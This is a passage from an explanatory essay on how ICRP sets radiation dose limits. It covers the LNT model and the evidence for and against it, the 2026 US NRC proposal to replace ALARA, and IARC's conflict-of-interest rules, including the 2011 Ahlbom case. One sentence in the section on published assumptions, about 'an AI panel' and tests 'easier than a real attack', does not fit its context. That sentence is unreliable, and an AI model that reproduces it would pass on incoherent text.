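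Researchers also couldn't check the figures by counting cancers among people exposed at the limit for a year, because the effect would be too small to detect. If 10,000 workers each received 20 mSv, the expected detriment would be equivalent to about eight deaths, but in a rich country roughly 4,000 of those workers would develop cancer at some point anyway. A slight difference in smoking between exposed and unexposed workers could easily produce a gap larger than eight cases. The 1 in 1,200 figure therefore depends on extrapolating from people who received much higher doses.

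### Drawing the line between tolerable and unacceptable

People disagree about whether a detriment of 1 in 25 over a working life is tolerable, and ICRP has tried more than one way of deciding.

In 1977 ICRP compared radiation work with other jobs. Industries with a good safety record had no more than about one accidental death a year for every 10,000 workers. ICRP reasoned that radiation work was about as safe, because most workers received far less than the limit, then 50 mSv a year. This argument held for the average worker, but it was much less convincing for someone who received 50 mSv every year.

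The 1990 Recommendations therefore consider a person exposed at the dose limit. They call an exposure unacceptable if nobody should have to put up with it in the normal running of an activity that society has chosen to allow. An exposure is tolerable if people would rather avoid it but can reasonably live with it, and acceptable once protection is as good as it reasonably can be. The dose limit is the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable.

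To find where exposure becomes unacceptable, ICRP assumed that workers received the same dose every year from age 18 to 65, and tested several annual doses between 10 and 50 mSv. For each, it considered the lifetime chance of a fatal cancer, the years of life lost, the non-fatal and inherited harm, and the ages at which the risk of death would be highest. With the 1990 coefficient, the lifetime detriment is about 13% at 50 mSv a year, which ICRP judged unacceptable, and about 5% at 20 mSv a year, which it judged just tolerable. It concluded that the dose over a working life should not exceed about 1 Sv.

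The main value judgment is how much risk a worker should bear. A commission that set the maximum at 3% would have arrived at about 11 mSv a year using the same science. ICRP acknowledges that its choice of limits "necessarily includes societal judgements" and that other societies might judge differently. It prefers that countries express such differences through stricter rules for particular sources rather than through different limits.

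The limit for the public involves even more judgment. The public's coefficient is higher than the workers', and a member of the public may be exposed for a lifetime instead of a career, but these differences explain only part of the gap between the workers' 20 mSv and the public's 1 mSv. A public limit with the same lifetime detriment as the workers' limit would be nearly 9 mSv a year.

The rest of the gap reflects a view about who should bear risk. Radiation workers are paid, trained and monitored, and they have some choice about the job, whereas a family living near a nuclear plant may not benefit from it directly. ICRP states this reasoning in its 2007 guidance, which generally reserves doses above 1 mSv for situations in which the exposed people benefit, and doses above 20 mSv for emergencies and other unusual cases.

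ICRP also compared the public limit with natural background radiation. Natural sources other than radon, a radioactive gas that varies greatly from house to house, give people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that in some places. Few people consider this difference when choosing where to live, which suggests that they would tolerate another 1 mSv. The comparison is a reasonable guide to what people tolerate, but as Lindell and colleagues also argue, the presence of natural radiation does not excuse a dose that someone could have prevented.

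ICRP is still working on these questions. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) treats both ideas as central to putting the system into practice. Tolerability determines where the limit should be, and reasonableness how far below it a dose should go.

### Why the limit is a ceiling

ICRP's three principles apply in sequence. The first requires that a use of radiation be justified before anyone calculates a dose. ICRP rules out a few uses almost entirely, such as adding radioactive substances to food, cosmetics or toys. For most others, governments decide whether the benefits outweigh the harm, though in medicine doctors usually decide. ICRP does not ask whether another technology would be even better, because it considers that question beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities.

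Optimisation comes next, and it needs a restriction of its own because the plan with the lowest total dose can concentrate that dose on one person. Suppose a nuclear plant has to repair a pipe. One expert welder could do the job quickly and receive 18 mSv, or four less experienced welders could share it and receive 6 mSv each, for a total of 24 mSv.

ICRP introduced "dose constraints" in 1990 to prevent this kind of unfairness. A constraint caps the dose one person may receive from one source. It is always lower than the dose limit and applies at the planning stage. If the plant has a constraint of 10 mSv for the repair, it must reject the first plan, even though 18 mSv is within the yearly limit. The plant should then look for ways to reduce the four welders' doses further, perhaps with shielding or a rehearsal. It need not reduce them as far as possible, since ICRP says that optimising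 protection is different from minimising dose.

The dose limit, the last check, caps one person's total dose from all regulated sources, while a constraint covers only one source. The limit therefore protects a welder who does similar repairs at several plants in the same year.

A plant that exceeds a constraint must review whether its protection was adequate and whether it chose the right constraint. Exceeding a limit is more serious, even though the biological risk at 21 mSv is barely different from the risk at 19 mSv. Lindell and colleagues call it a sign that management has failed to keep control, though it does not call for medical action unless the dose is much higher than the limit.

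Under the LNT model, doses below the limit still carry some risk. Lindell and colleagues consider optimisation the most demanding and effective part of the system. ICRP credits optimisation with large reductions in doses to workers and the public over several decades.

But optimisation is harder to enforce than a limit. An inspector can quickly compare a dose record with the 20 mSv limit, but has to know a good deal about a plant to judge whether its managers did everything reasonable. ICRP advises regulators to focus on the employer's procedures and judgments instead of demanding a particular result. This approach relies heavily on the competence and good faith of both regulators and employers.

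### How the limits came down

The main limits have fallen considerably since ICRP was founded. The table gives older figures in modern units, and those before 1956 are approximate.

| Year | Workers, mSv a year | Public, mSv a year | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 1,000 | None | Shorter working hours for medical staff |
| 1934 | 200 | None | Belief in a safe threshold |
| 1951 | 150 | None | A weekly limit of about 3 mSv |
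| 1956 | 50 | 5 | Cancer in radiologists and bomb survivors, and the growth of nuclear energy |
| 1977 | 50 | 5 | First numerical estimates of cancer risk |
| 1985 | 50 | 1 | A statement from ICRP's meeting in Paris |
| 1990 | 20 on average | 1 | Higher risk estimates from bomb survivors |
| 2007 | 20 on average | 1 | Slightly lower risk estimates |

The early limits were meant to prevent visible injuries such as burns. ICRP assumed that people could tolerate some radiation without harm, and it tried to keep exposure below that level. By 1954 this assumption was hard to defend, because American radiologists were developing more cancers than expected and the first signs of excess leukaemia had appeared among survivors of the atomic bombs. ICRP began to advise reducing all exposure to "the lowest possible level".

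That advice was impractical if taken literally, and ICRP gradually softened it. The wording became "as low as practicable" in 1959, "as low as readily achievable" in 1966 and "as low as reasonably achievable" in 1973. The last version, often shortened to ALARA, is still the usual name for optimisation.

Military and industrial uses of nuclear energy were growing in the same years. Radiation had become a concern for people who had never worked with it, so ICRP added limits for the public.

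ICRP set the 50 mSv limit for workers in 1956 but did not quantify the risk of cancer until 1977, when it found the existing limit satisfactory. A fresh calculation would probably not have produced exactly the same figure.

The 1990 reduction had a clearer scientific cause. Researchers had recalculated how much radiation the bomb survivors received, and longer follow-up had found more cancer deaths. In 1977 ICRP had put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert. By 1990 its estimate for workers was 4%. The limit fell proportionally less, from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. ICRP softened the change by letting employers average over five years, so a worker can still receive 50 mSv in one year if the other four average no more than 12.5.

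In 2007, by contrast, ICRP's estimate of the total detriment for workers fell by a quarter. Keeping the risk constant would have meant raising the limit to about 27 mSv, but ICRP left its limits unchanged. It considered the differences too small to matter in practice, given the uncertainties, and it wanted to keep national regulations stable. It also warned that the lower estimate of inherited harm was no reason to allow higher doses to the reproductive organs.

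ICRP has good reason for this caution, because changing a limit is expensive and estimates that have fallen may rise again. But it also means that ICRP responds differently to rises and falls in estimated risk. It lowered the limit in 1990 partly because the estimate had risen, but left the limit unchanged when the estimate fell in 2007.

The most recent reduction concerns the lens of the eye, which has its own limit because radiation can cause cataracts. In 2007 the limit for workers was 150 mSv a year. ICRP already had doubts about that figure. A task group was reviewing it, new data were expected, and in its recommendations ICRP urged particular care with eye exposure in the meantime.

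In April 2011 ICRP cut the limit for the lens of the eye to 20 mSv a year, with the same averaging rule as for the whole body. It later published the supporting evidence, including tables of weaknesses in earlier studies of radiation and cataracts. Cataracts take longer to appear after lower doses, and many of those studies had ended too early to detect them, so they set the threshold too high. ICRP now puts the threshold at about 0.5 Gy.

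A worker exposed to X-rays at the old limit would have passed that threshold in a little over three years, compared with 25 years at the new limit. The change especially helps doctors who work close to X-ray beams, but 25 years is still shorter than a full career. Staying within the limit every year therefore does not guarantee safety, even for an injury that ICRP believes has a threshold, and these doctors still need a shield or protective glasses.

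### The review now under way

ICRP is preparing to replace the 2007 Recommendations. It began in 2021 with a paper inviting suggestions for changes, then held an online workshop that drew about 1,500 participants from 100 countries. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* divides the work into three phases: choosing topics, developing them through task groups, and combining the results into new general recommendations. ICRP has essentially finished choosing topics, and a record number of task groups are at work.

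ICRP wants the new system to be simpler. By its own count, the 1990 Recommendations and the reports that followed contained some 30 different numerical restrictions on individual doses, justified in many ways. The 2007 Recommendations grouped most of them into three bands but kept a complicated vocabulary of limits, constraints and reference levels.

Several groups are examining questions that could affect the limits. ICRP (2026) reported in April that its committee on radiation effects had discussed working parties on dose limits and on uncertainties. One task group is considering whether protection should take more account of differences between individuals, which could reopen ICRP's decision to average over age and sex. Another is reviewing how ICRP classifies the harmful effects of radiation. At least one of the committee's reports should reach critical reviewers in 2027.

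Drafting is at an early stage. ICRP has set up a seven-person Strategic Planning Group, led by Simon Bouffler of Imperial College London, to decide the structure of the new recommendations, assign writers to each part and set the timetable. The group is starting from an annotated table of contents. It will also consult international organisations and give them time to assess what the changes would mean in practice.

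ICRP aims to publish its next Recommendations around 2030, about 23 years after the 2007 edition. The 1990 edition came 13 years after its predecessor, and the 2007 edition came 17 years after that. ICRP can correct a single number between editions, as it did with the public limit in 1985 and the eye limit in 2011. National law would take longer still to change, since the international standards based on the 1977 and 1990 editions each appeared five or six years after them.

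## What each body does when the data run out

Most of the evidence that radiation causes cancer comes from people who received far more than ICRP's limits allow. IARC often has the same problem with chemicals, because the factory workers and farmers in its studies may have had much higher exposures than the general public. IARC doesn't estimate the risk at lower exposures, but ICRP does so using an assumption, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which it publishes along with its limits.

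### Why IARC does not extrapolate

Some of the studies that an IARC Working Group reads let researchers estimate how cancer risk changes with exposure. IARC accepts these estimates within the range of the data, but extending them to lower exposures, or from laboratory animals to people, is outside a Working Group's scope. So is reviewing other health agencies' risk calculations. If the workers in a study breathed between 10 and 100 units of a solvent, the panel can consider the trend within that range, but it will not estimate the risk to a family whose home contains 0.1 units.

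IARC can stop there because a category does not need a number, but it still draws some conclusions that go beyond the data. It put BBzP in Group 2B largely because of tumours in rats. This required an inference from rats to people, but IARC did not calculate how many people might develop cancer.

IARC also has a practical reason to be cautious about extrapolating. It has classified more than 1,000 agents that act on the body in different ways, and a single rule is unlikely to suit them all. ICRP deals only with ionising radiation, whose doses scientists have measured for decades.

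A regulator who wants to limit the solvent in homes must still choose a method for estimating the risk at low exposures, and regulators in two countries may choose different methods. Members of the public may also assume, for example, that any amount of a Group 1 agent is dangerous.

### The straight line and its rivals

On a graph of added cancer risk against radiation dose, the results from the atomic bomb survivors rise steadily at high doses. Below about 100 mSv, they scatter so much that several different curves would fit. The LNT model extends the high-dose trend in a straight line down to zero dose and zero added risk, so halving the dose always halves the added risk.

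| Model | Line near zero dose | Meaning for low doses |
|---|---|---|
| LNT | Straight | Risk is proportional to dose |
| Threshold | Flat at zero, then rising | No added risk below a certain dose |
| Hormesis | Below zero, then rising | Small doses protect against cancer |
| Upward curve | Shallow, then steeper | Less risk than high-dose results suggest |
| Downward curve | Steep, then flatter | More risk than high-dose results suggest |

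In a 2026 proposal to revise its radiation rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes ICRP as calling the support for the linear no-threshold (LNT) model considerable but not decisive. ICRP considers it "generally impossible to determine, on epidemiological grounds alone" whether doses of a few tens of millisieverts increase the risk of cancer.

ICRP calls the factor of two by which it reduces most cancer risks the "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor". The reasoning comes from studies of how radiation damages cells. A single track of radiation can do some damage by itself, in proportion to the dose. Two tracks that strike close together can do further damage, in proportion to the square of the dose:

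risk = a × dose + b × dose²

At low doses the squared term almost disappears. Suppose a and b are equal and the dose is in grays. The risk at 1 Gy is then 2a, so a straight line from that point to zero has a slope of 2a. But the curve's slope near zero is only a, so the straight line would overstate the risk of a small dose by a factor of two. Similar reasoning applies to a larger dose received slowly, because cells have time to repair damage from one track before the next arrives. ICRP does not halve its estimate for leukaemia, because its leukaemia model already curves upwards.

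The NRC describes the value of this factor as uncertain and a matter of scientific judgment. Without the factor, the detriment for someone who receives the maximum dose throughout a working life would be nearly 8% instead of 3.9%. To keep it at 3.9%, ICRP would have to cut the workers' limit to little more than 10 mSv a year.

### The atomic bomb survivors

The Life Span Study has tracked deaths among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950, and new cancers since 1958. Researchers estimate each person's dose from where they were and what shielded them, then compare cancer rates at different doses. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* describes how heavily ICRP relied on this study in 2007, when it used the survivors' data to model leukaemia and ten categories of solid cancer (cancers outside the blood and lymph). ICRP's solid cancer models were all linear.

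According to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (2025), earlier analyses found that a dose of 1 Gy at age 30 raised the rate of new solid cancers at age 70 by 47%, and the rate of deaths from them by 42%. Risk appeared to rise in a straight line with dose over the full range. More recent analyses suggest an upward curve, which would fit ICRP's decision to halve the slope, but the reasons for the curve are unclear. Most cancers fit a straight line reasonably well, but basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, is better described by a model with a threshold of 0.63 Gy.

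At low doses the results are weaker. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) summarises an analysis that found a statistically significant increase in solid cancers among women who received 125 to 175 milligrays (mGy). For the gamma rays in these studies, a milligray is roughly a millisievert. The increases among women at 20 to 125 mGy and men below 300 mGy were not significant. These non-significant results are weak evidence for a threshold, because a small real effect would look much the same in a group of this size.

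The survivors are also an unusual population. They received their doses almost instantly, they lived through the bombings, and conscription had already taken many healthy adults out of the two cities. Their doses are also disputed. *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects* (2026) discusses a 2025 paper by Ohtaki and colleagues, who inferred that leftover radiation west of the Hiroshima explosion gave some men more than 2,000 mSv, compared with the established estimate of 20 to 30 mSv. If they are right, the Life Span Study has badly underestimated some of its members' doses.

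### The nuclear workers

Nuclear workers are a better match for the people ICRP's limits protect, because they receive small doses over many years and their badges record the doses. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines the records of 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) compared the workers' cumulative doses with their causes of death, allowing ten years for a cancer to develop and adjusting for age, sex, country, job type and several other factors.

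By the end of the follow-up, 28,089 of the workers had died of solid cancers. The death rate rose by 52% per gray. The average worker had accumulated only about 18 mGy, so this increase implies that radiation caused around 250 of the deaths.

| Cumulative doses in the analysis | Increase in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
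| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The study found a rise in cancer deaths even among workers whose total dose was 50 mGy or less. Below 20 mGy, the confidence interval is so wide that the result is compatible with harm, no effect or protection.

The slope was steeper at low doses than over the full range, whereas recent analyses of the survivors suggest the opposite. Poor early records may partly explain this difference. Among workers hired before 1958, when badges were less accurate, the increase was 20% per gray and could have been due to chance, compared with 122% among those hired later.

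The researchers had no data on individual smoking, so they checked for its influence indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the increase fell only slightly, to 46%. They also found little sign that deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking often causes, rose with dose. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though these checks cannot rule out a small effect.

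INWORKS fits poorly with the factor of two by which ICRP halves the estimated harm from slow exposure. Male survivors exposed to the bombs between the ages of 20 and 60 had an increase of 32% per sievert. On ICRP's assumption, the workers' figure should have been about 16%, which is below the bottom of the INWORKS interval. The survivors' figure is itself very uncertain, so the comparison does not prove that ICRP is wrong. But Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that radiation does less harm per unit of dose when people receive it slowly.

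Other results are mostly consistent with this. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) reports a much steeper increase for leukaemia among the INWORKS workers, 268% per gray. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations Living Around the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (2026) reports findings consistent with an earlier study of fallout in Kazakhstan, in which solid cancers increased by 177% per sievert. The main exception is a study of workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant. It found a slope three to four times lower than that of INWORKS, but many early Mayak workers had high and poorly measured doses.

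### How many people a study would need

Suppose researchers compared an exposed group with an unexposed group of the same size and followed everyone until death. The NRC cites an estimate that 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. With the INWORKS slope, a dose of 100 mGy would raise this to 21.04%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about this many people in each group:

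n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who die of solid cancer, and 7.85 follows from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

| Dose | Added deaths per 10,000 people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mGy | 1,040 | 270 |
| 100 mGy | 104 | 24,000 |
| 20 mGy | 21 | 580,000 |
| 10 mGy | 10 | 2.3 million |
| 1 mGy | 1 | 230 million |

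Studying a dose ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many people. A study of 1 mGy, the yearly limit for the public, would need more people than live in the United States. INWORKS needed fewer people than the table indicates because some of its workers had accumulated several hundred milligrays.

A larger study would not remove the bias from small differences in smoking, either. Testing LNT directly at the doses most people receive is therefore practically impossible, so regulators have to choose between models based partly on biology and partly on how cautious they want to be.

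### The case against LNT

Critics' main biological argument is that cells repair damaged DNA and may respond to a small dose by strengthening their defences. If repair keeps up with the damage below some threshold, doses below it cause no cancer. The NRC accepts that such mechanisms complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. But its staff argued in 2012 that a threshold would exist only if repair were completely effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could not cause harm. They also saw no reason why the body's defences would treat tumours caused by radiation differently from other tumours. This is a strong reply, because those defences already fail often enough for a fifth of the population to die of solid cancer, and a little more damage should raise that failure rate slightly.

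Even a real threshold might not help the critics much. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, while American workers are allowed up to 50 mSv a year.

Some critics go further and argue that low doses are beneficial. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions against LNT that relied partly on this idea. Among other changes, the petitioners wanted to double the workers' limit to 100 mSv and raise the public limit to the same level. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence of a benefit.

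The studies behind the idea are fragile. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* (2018) notes that places with high natural radiation often have less cancer, but many of them are at high altitude and have cleaner air. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town famous for its radon, also seemed to have low cancer mortality, but researchers who later grouped them by the radon levels in their homes found no difference between the groups.

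The NRC also makes a more practical objection about cost. It argues that because LNT assumes no safe dose, the ALARA rule on optimisation no longer tells plants when to stop reducing doses, and that they make expensive reductions of little value. This objection concerns how people apply the model, so it would stand even if LNT were exactly right. The savings look modest. The NRC estimates that its whole package of changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, though it did not quantify every benefit.

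LNT may also frighten some people into refusing a useful scan because they hear that no dose is safe. But under the model, most low doses carry very small risks, and ICRP advises against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations. Explaining this more clearly would address the fear better than adopting a threshold for which there is little evidence.

### The US order to reconsider LNT

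On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. It directs the NRC to reconsider its reliance on LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed. The order calls LNT "flawed", according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

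The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and some that contractors run, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC, which regulates commercial reactors and most other civilian uses of radioactive material, proposed revisions to its radiation standards on 1 July. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), says they could be the NRC's most significant since 1991.

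The NRC proposes to keep LNT because it found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also rejects setting a dose below which radiation is assumed not to cause cancer, because scientists have not established such a threshold. The main yearly limits would stay the same, but plants could apply for higher public limits in particular cases, and workers could exceed their yearly limit if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit.

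ALARA, however, would disappear from the regulations. A "graded approach" would replace it, with stricter precautions as doses get closer to the limit. An employer who could cheaply reduce a worker's dose from 15 mSv to 5 mSv would have to do so only if 15 mSv was high enough to trigger extra measures.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity and does not lower the bar on safety. The agency also said its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, according to the Associated Press report by McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The claim about limits is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, which found more cancer deaths as doses rose even among workers with lifetime totals below 50 mGy, an amount US limits allow a worker to receive in one year.

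The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the NRC of giving in to political pressure even though the agency confirmed the science behind LNT. The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state regulators, sent the NRC comments in January. The NRC replied on 26 February that a separate executive order had changed how and when it could consult outsiders.

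The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission set a different policy based on similar science. Its commentary *INWORKS* concludes that the 2023 study supports the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and requires no immediate action. The commission still requires doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and it expects ICRP to consider the study in its next general recommendations.

The public comment period on the American proposal closed on 31 August, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. Speakers at a meeting covered by the American Institute of Physics expected final rules in November 2026.

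### The value of a published assumption

The dispute shows an advantage of ICRP's approach. Because LNT is a published assumption, the order could name it, and the NRC had to explain publicly whether it had anything better. In 2021, the NRC had defended ALARA, arguing that it required only reasonable efforts. Anyone can compare that defence with the 2026 proposal and see that the agency changed its policy without finding a replacement for LNT.

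Publishing an assumption also lets scientists test it. Because ICRP disclosed its factor of two, Richardson and colleagues could compare it with the records of 309,932 workers. If ICRP had adjusted its estimates without disclosing the factor, outsiders would have seen only the final limit and would not have known which part of the calculation to question.

IARC openly states that it does not extrapolate, but officials who use its classifications may do so without stating their assumptions. If an official bans a Group 1 chemical at every dose, or ignores it at low doses, without explaining the assumed relationship between dose and risk, critics have no specific assumption to test.

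A published assumption is an easy political target, and a government can still accept the science while dropping the precautions based on it. But IARC publishes no such assumption and has still faced political pressure in the United States. Whenever its tests were easier than a real attack, an AI panel would face the same choice between reporting only what the tests showed and publishing a rule for what to assume about the rest.

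## Who may sit on the panel: conflicts of interest

IARC and ICRP both leave difficult judgments to experts, so their results depend partly on who the experts are. The people who know most about a chemical may have worked for the company that makes it, or built their reputations on showing that it is harmful. IARC therefore lets some experts with a conflict of interest attend its meetings but not take part in the decision.

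### Five kinds of participant

IARC created a new category, the Invited Specialist, for experts whose knowledge the panel needs but who have a conflict of interest. Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, who worked on the Monographs, explain why in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (2004). They saw a tension between using the best-qualified experts and producing evaluations that nobody had reason to think biased, because companies were paying for many of the relevant studies and some researchers had a long history of company funding.

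IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sets out what each kind of participant may do.

| Participant | Draft text | Join discussions | Evaluate | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited Specialist | On exposure only | Yes | No | No |
| Health agency representative | No | When a chair allows it | No | No |
| Observer | No | When a chair allows it | No | No |
| IARC staff | When a chair asks | Yes | Only to explain the rules | No |

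An Invited Specialist who once ran a factory's monitoring programme could write about how much of a chemical the workers breathed in, but not about whether they developed cancer. The specialist can still speak in discussions, and a good argument about a flaw in a study might change the panel's rating. IARC tells the other participants about the conflict so they can allow for it.

IARC's staff find most members through literature searches. They look for a range of scientific views as well as expertise, and since 2006 they have also taken nominations from the public. The staff pick the Meeting Chair, but the members can propose someone else when the meeting opens.

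IARC expects members to avoid paid work related to the agents they evaluate until the full volume is published. Because the volumes run late, this can last more than a year. After publication, a member could become a paid expert witness in a lawsuit about the same chemical.

### The declaration of interests

People must complete WHO's declaration form before IARC invites them to a meeting. The version posted by WHO (2018) covers much more than company salaries.

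| Subject | What the expert must declare |
|---|---|
| Jobs and consulting | Pay in the past four years from any organisation with an interest in the subject |
| Research support | Funding in the past four years for the expert or their research unit, and equipment, travel or other help worth over $1,000 |
| Investments | Current holdings worth over $5,000, apart from broad funds, and business interests such as board memberships |
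| Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights or know-how that the result could make more or less valuable |
| Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony in the past three years for a company or other organisation, and any post, paid or unpaid, that involved defending a position |
| Other people's interests | Benefits or losses for siblings, adult children, close colleagues or the expert's department |
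| Tobacco | Any professional relationship with the industry in the past four years, whatever the meeting is about |

The form treats the interests of a spouse, partner or child as the expert's own. IARC counts pay for serving as an expert witness as consulting. If an expert declares an interest but leaves out its value, WHO assumes the interest is significant.

An expert who answers "yes" on the form may still be allowed to serve. Under WHO's guidelines, staff should disregard interests that are trivial, unrelated to the subject or no longer current. For the rest, they weigh how strongly the interest might influence the expert against the available ways to protect the decision, and consider whether someone else could do the job. They can let the expert take part and disclose the interest publicly, or exclude the expert from some or all of the work.

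WHO suggests asking whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might conclude that an expert's interest had tainted the meeting. If so, disclosure is not enough. This is a sensible test of public confidence, but how an interest looks may differ from how much it affects the expert's judgment.

The guidelines count an interest as current for four years after it ends. A toxicologist who spent 20 years at a pesticide company and left five years ago may therefore have no conflict under the rules, although the loyalties and habits of mind from that job could last much longer. But a permanent ban would exclude former company scientists, who may understand industrial exposure better than anyone else.

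IARC asks Observers to declare their interests, which WHO doesn't do because their affiliations are already obvious. IARC also posts participants' names and a summary of their interests about two months before a meeting, while WHO's minimum for advisory bodies is two weeks. Outsiders can use the two months to tell IARC about interests that an expert has left out.

The forms stay confidential, and IARC publishes only the interests it considers relevant and significant, so outsiders have to trust its decisions about what to omit.

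### The 2025 pesticide meeting

The meeting on atrazine, alachlor and vinclozolin shows how the categories work when companies have a lot at stake. IARC's *List of Participants* (2025) names 23 members, one of whom could not attend, and no Invited Specialists. There were four Observers:

- Alex Charlton worked for Syngenta, which made and sold products containing the agents under review.
- Nicolo Visconti worked for Bayer, which did the same.
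- Monika Kemeny worked for BASF, which owned intellectual property on mixtures containing some of them.
- Remi Bars worked for a regulatory consultancy, and the pesticide trade association CropLife International supported the trip.

Cattley, De Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin*, add that Bars had once worked for Bayer.

Observers can hear the panel discuss their employers' products, but IARC's guidelines, last updated in March 2026, restrict what else they may do. They may not contact members before, during or after the meeting, give them papers or buy them a drink. They may not sit with the experts, even at lunch. A chair can invite an Observer to comment, usually after a discussion of the data, but Observers must stay silent during the evaluation. They may not record the meeting, and they may not comment publicly until IARC lifts its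 press embargo. IARC can expel an Observer who breaks the rules and refuse to admit the sponsor to future meetings.

This lets companies point out a missed study or a factual mistake without giving them a vote. They can also see whether the panel followed its own procedures, which matters because IARC never releases the drafts.

IARC tries to balance Observers with different perspectives, but all four in 2025 had links to the pesticide industry. The cost of attending is probably part of the reason. IARC's *Request for Observer Status* (2024) required Observers to pay their own travel and hotel costs. Two decades earlier, Cogliano and colleagues had identified unequal resources as an obstacle to balance. A week in Lyon is much harder for a farmworkers' union to afford than for Syngenta. IARC could improve the balance by paying for Observers from groups that cannot afford to come.

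All 22 members who attended declared no competing interests, which means that IARC saw nothing it considered significant. Some may still have had a connection with a pesticide company or a campaign group at some point, because IARC leaves out minor interests.

### The exclusion of Anders Ahlbom

A harder case came up in May 2011, two days before a Working Group met to evaluate radiofrequency radiation, including the kind mobile phones emit. Anders Ahlbom, an epidemiologist at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, was due to join the group and widely expected to lead its subgroup on cancer in humans. According to Microwave News' *IARC Drops Anders Ahlbom from RF–Cancer Panel* (2011), the Swedish journalist Mona Nilsson discovered that he was a director of his brother's consulting firm in Brussels, which advised clients on telecommunications. He had not mentioned the firm in his declaration.

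IARC told Ahlbom that he could attend only as an Invited Specialist. He declined, resigned from the firm's board and said that he received no money from it. Ahlbom called IARC's decision an exclusion, but IARC said that it had not removed him. The finished volume, *Non-Ionizing Radiation, Part 2* (2013), lists him as an Invited Specialist who withdrew, but omits that he did so only after IARC had taken away his full membership.

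An IARC spokesman said that anyone in the street would see a conflict of interest. WHO's test is similar, except that the observer is well informed. *IARC, the RF–Cancer Review & the Ahlbom Affair* (Microwave News, 2011) reports that Ahlbom had told IARC the firm's telecommunications work concerned fibre optics, which do not emit radiofrequency radiation. Someone who knew this might have been less concerned about a conflict.

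Other people with interests in the subject kept their places. The published volume discloses these, among others:

| Participant | Interest | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Sim | Shares worth under €5,000 in Telstra, an Australian phone company | Member |
| René de Seze | Over €100,000 in research support, ending in 2009, from a foundation with half its budget from industry; a report for a plaintiff's lawyer | Member |
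| Niels Kuster | President and shareholder of a company controlling two makers of radiation-measuring equipment and related products | Invited Specialist |
| Anders Ahlbom | Director of his brother's consulting firm until May 2011 | Invited Specialist, withdrew |

Sim's shares were a small but direct stake in a phone company, which on paper looks closer to the subject than Ahlbom's unpaid seat on a consultancy's board. Ahlbom's position was worse because he had not declared the directorship and was apparently going to lead the subgroup that would propose the rating for human evidence. IARC's decision to exclude him was defensible for those reasons, though the directorship alone would have been a fairly weak ground.

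Ahlbom then asked IARC to remove Lennart Hardell, a Swedish researcher whose studies had found more tumours among mobile phone users. He argued that Hardell had recruited a consultant who profited from people's fear of electromagnetic fields. Hardell replied that the consultant was not on his research team and had not been paid for her university appointment. IARC took no action. Twenty scientists, several of them Ahlbom's colleagues, complained that IARC had given in to journalists or pressure groups while keeping people with more serious conflicts.

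The dispute probably did not change the outcome, because the panel's decision to put radiofrequency radiation in Group 2B was close to unanimous, according to Microwave News. Ahlbom's vote would not have changed the result, although as a subgroup leader he could have influenced other members. Microwave News' *Ahlbom Resigns Swedish Radiation Post* reports that he later stepped down as chair of an expert group at Sweden's radiation authority, which then closed its own investigation of his directorship.

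The case also shows that IARC depends on outsiders to find what experts leave out. A journalist discovered Ahlbom's directorship, and IARC had only two days to react. The published declarations were not always complete either. Microwave News' *COI Statement for IARC's RF Review Updated* reports that Lancet Oncology corrected Kuster's declaration after the meeting to add detail about his work for industry.

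### Experts who judge their own studies

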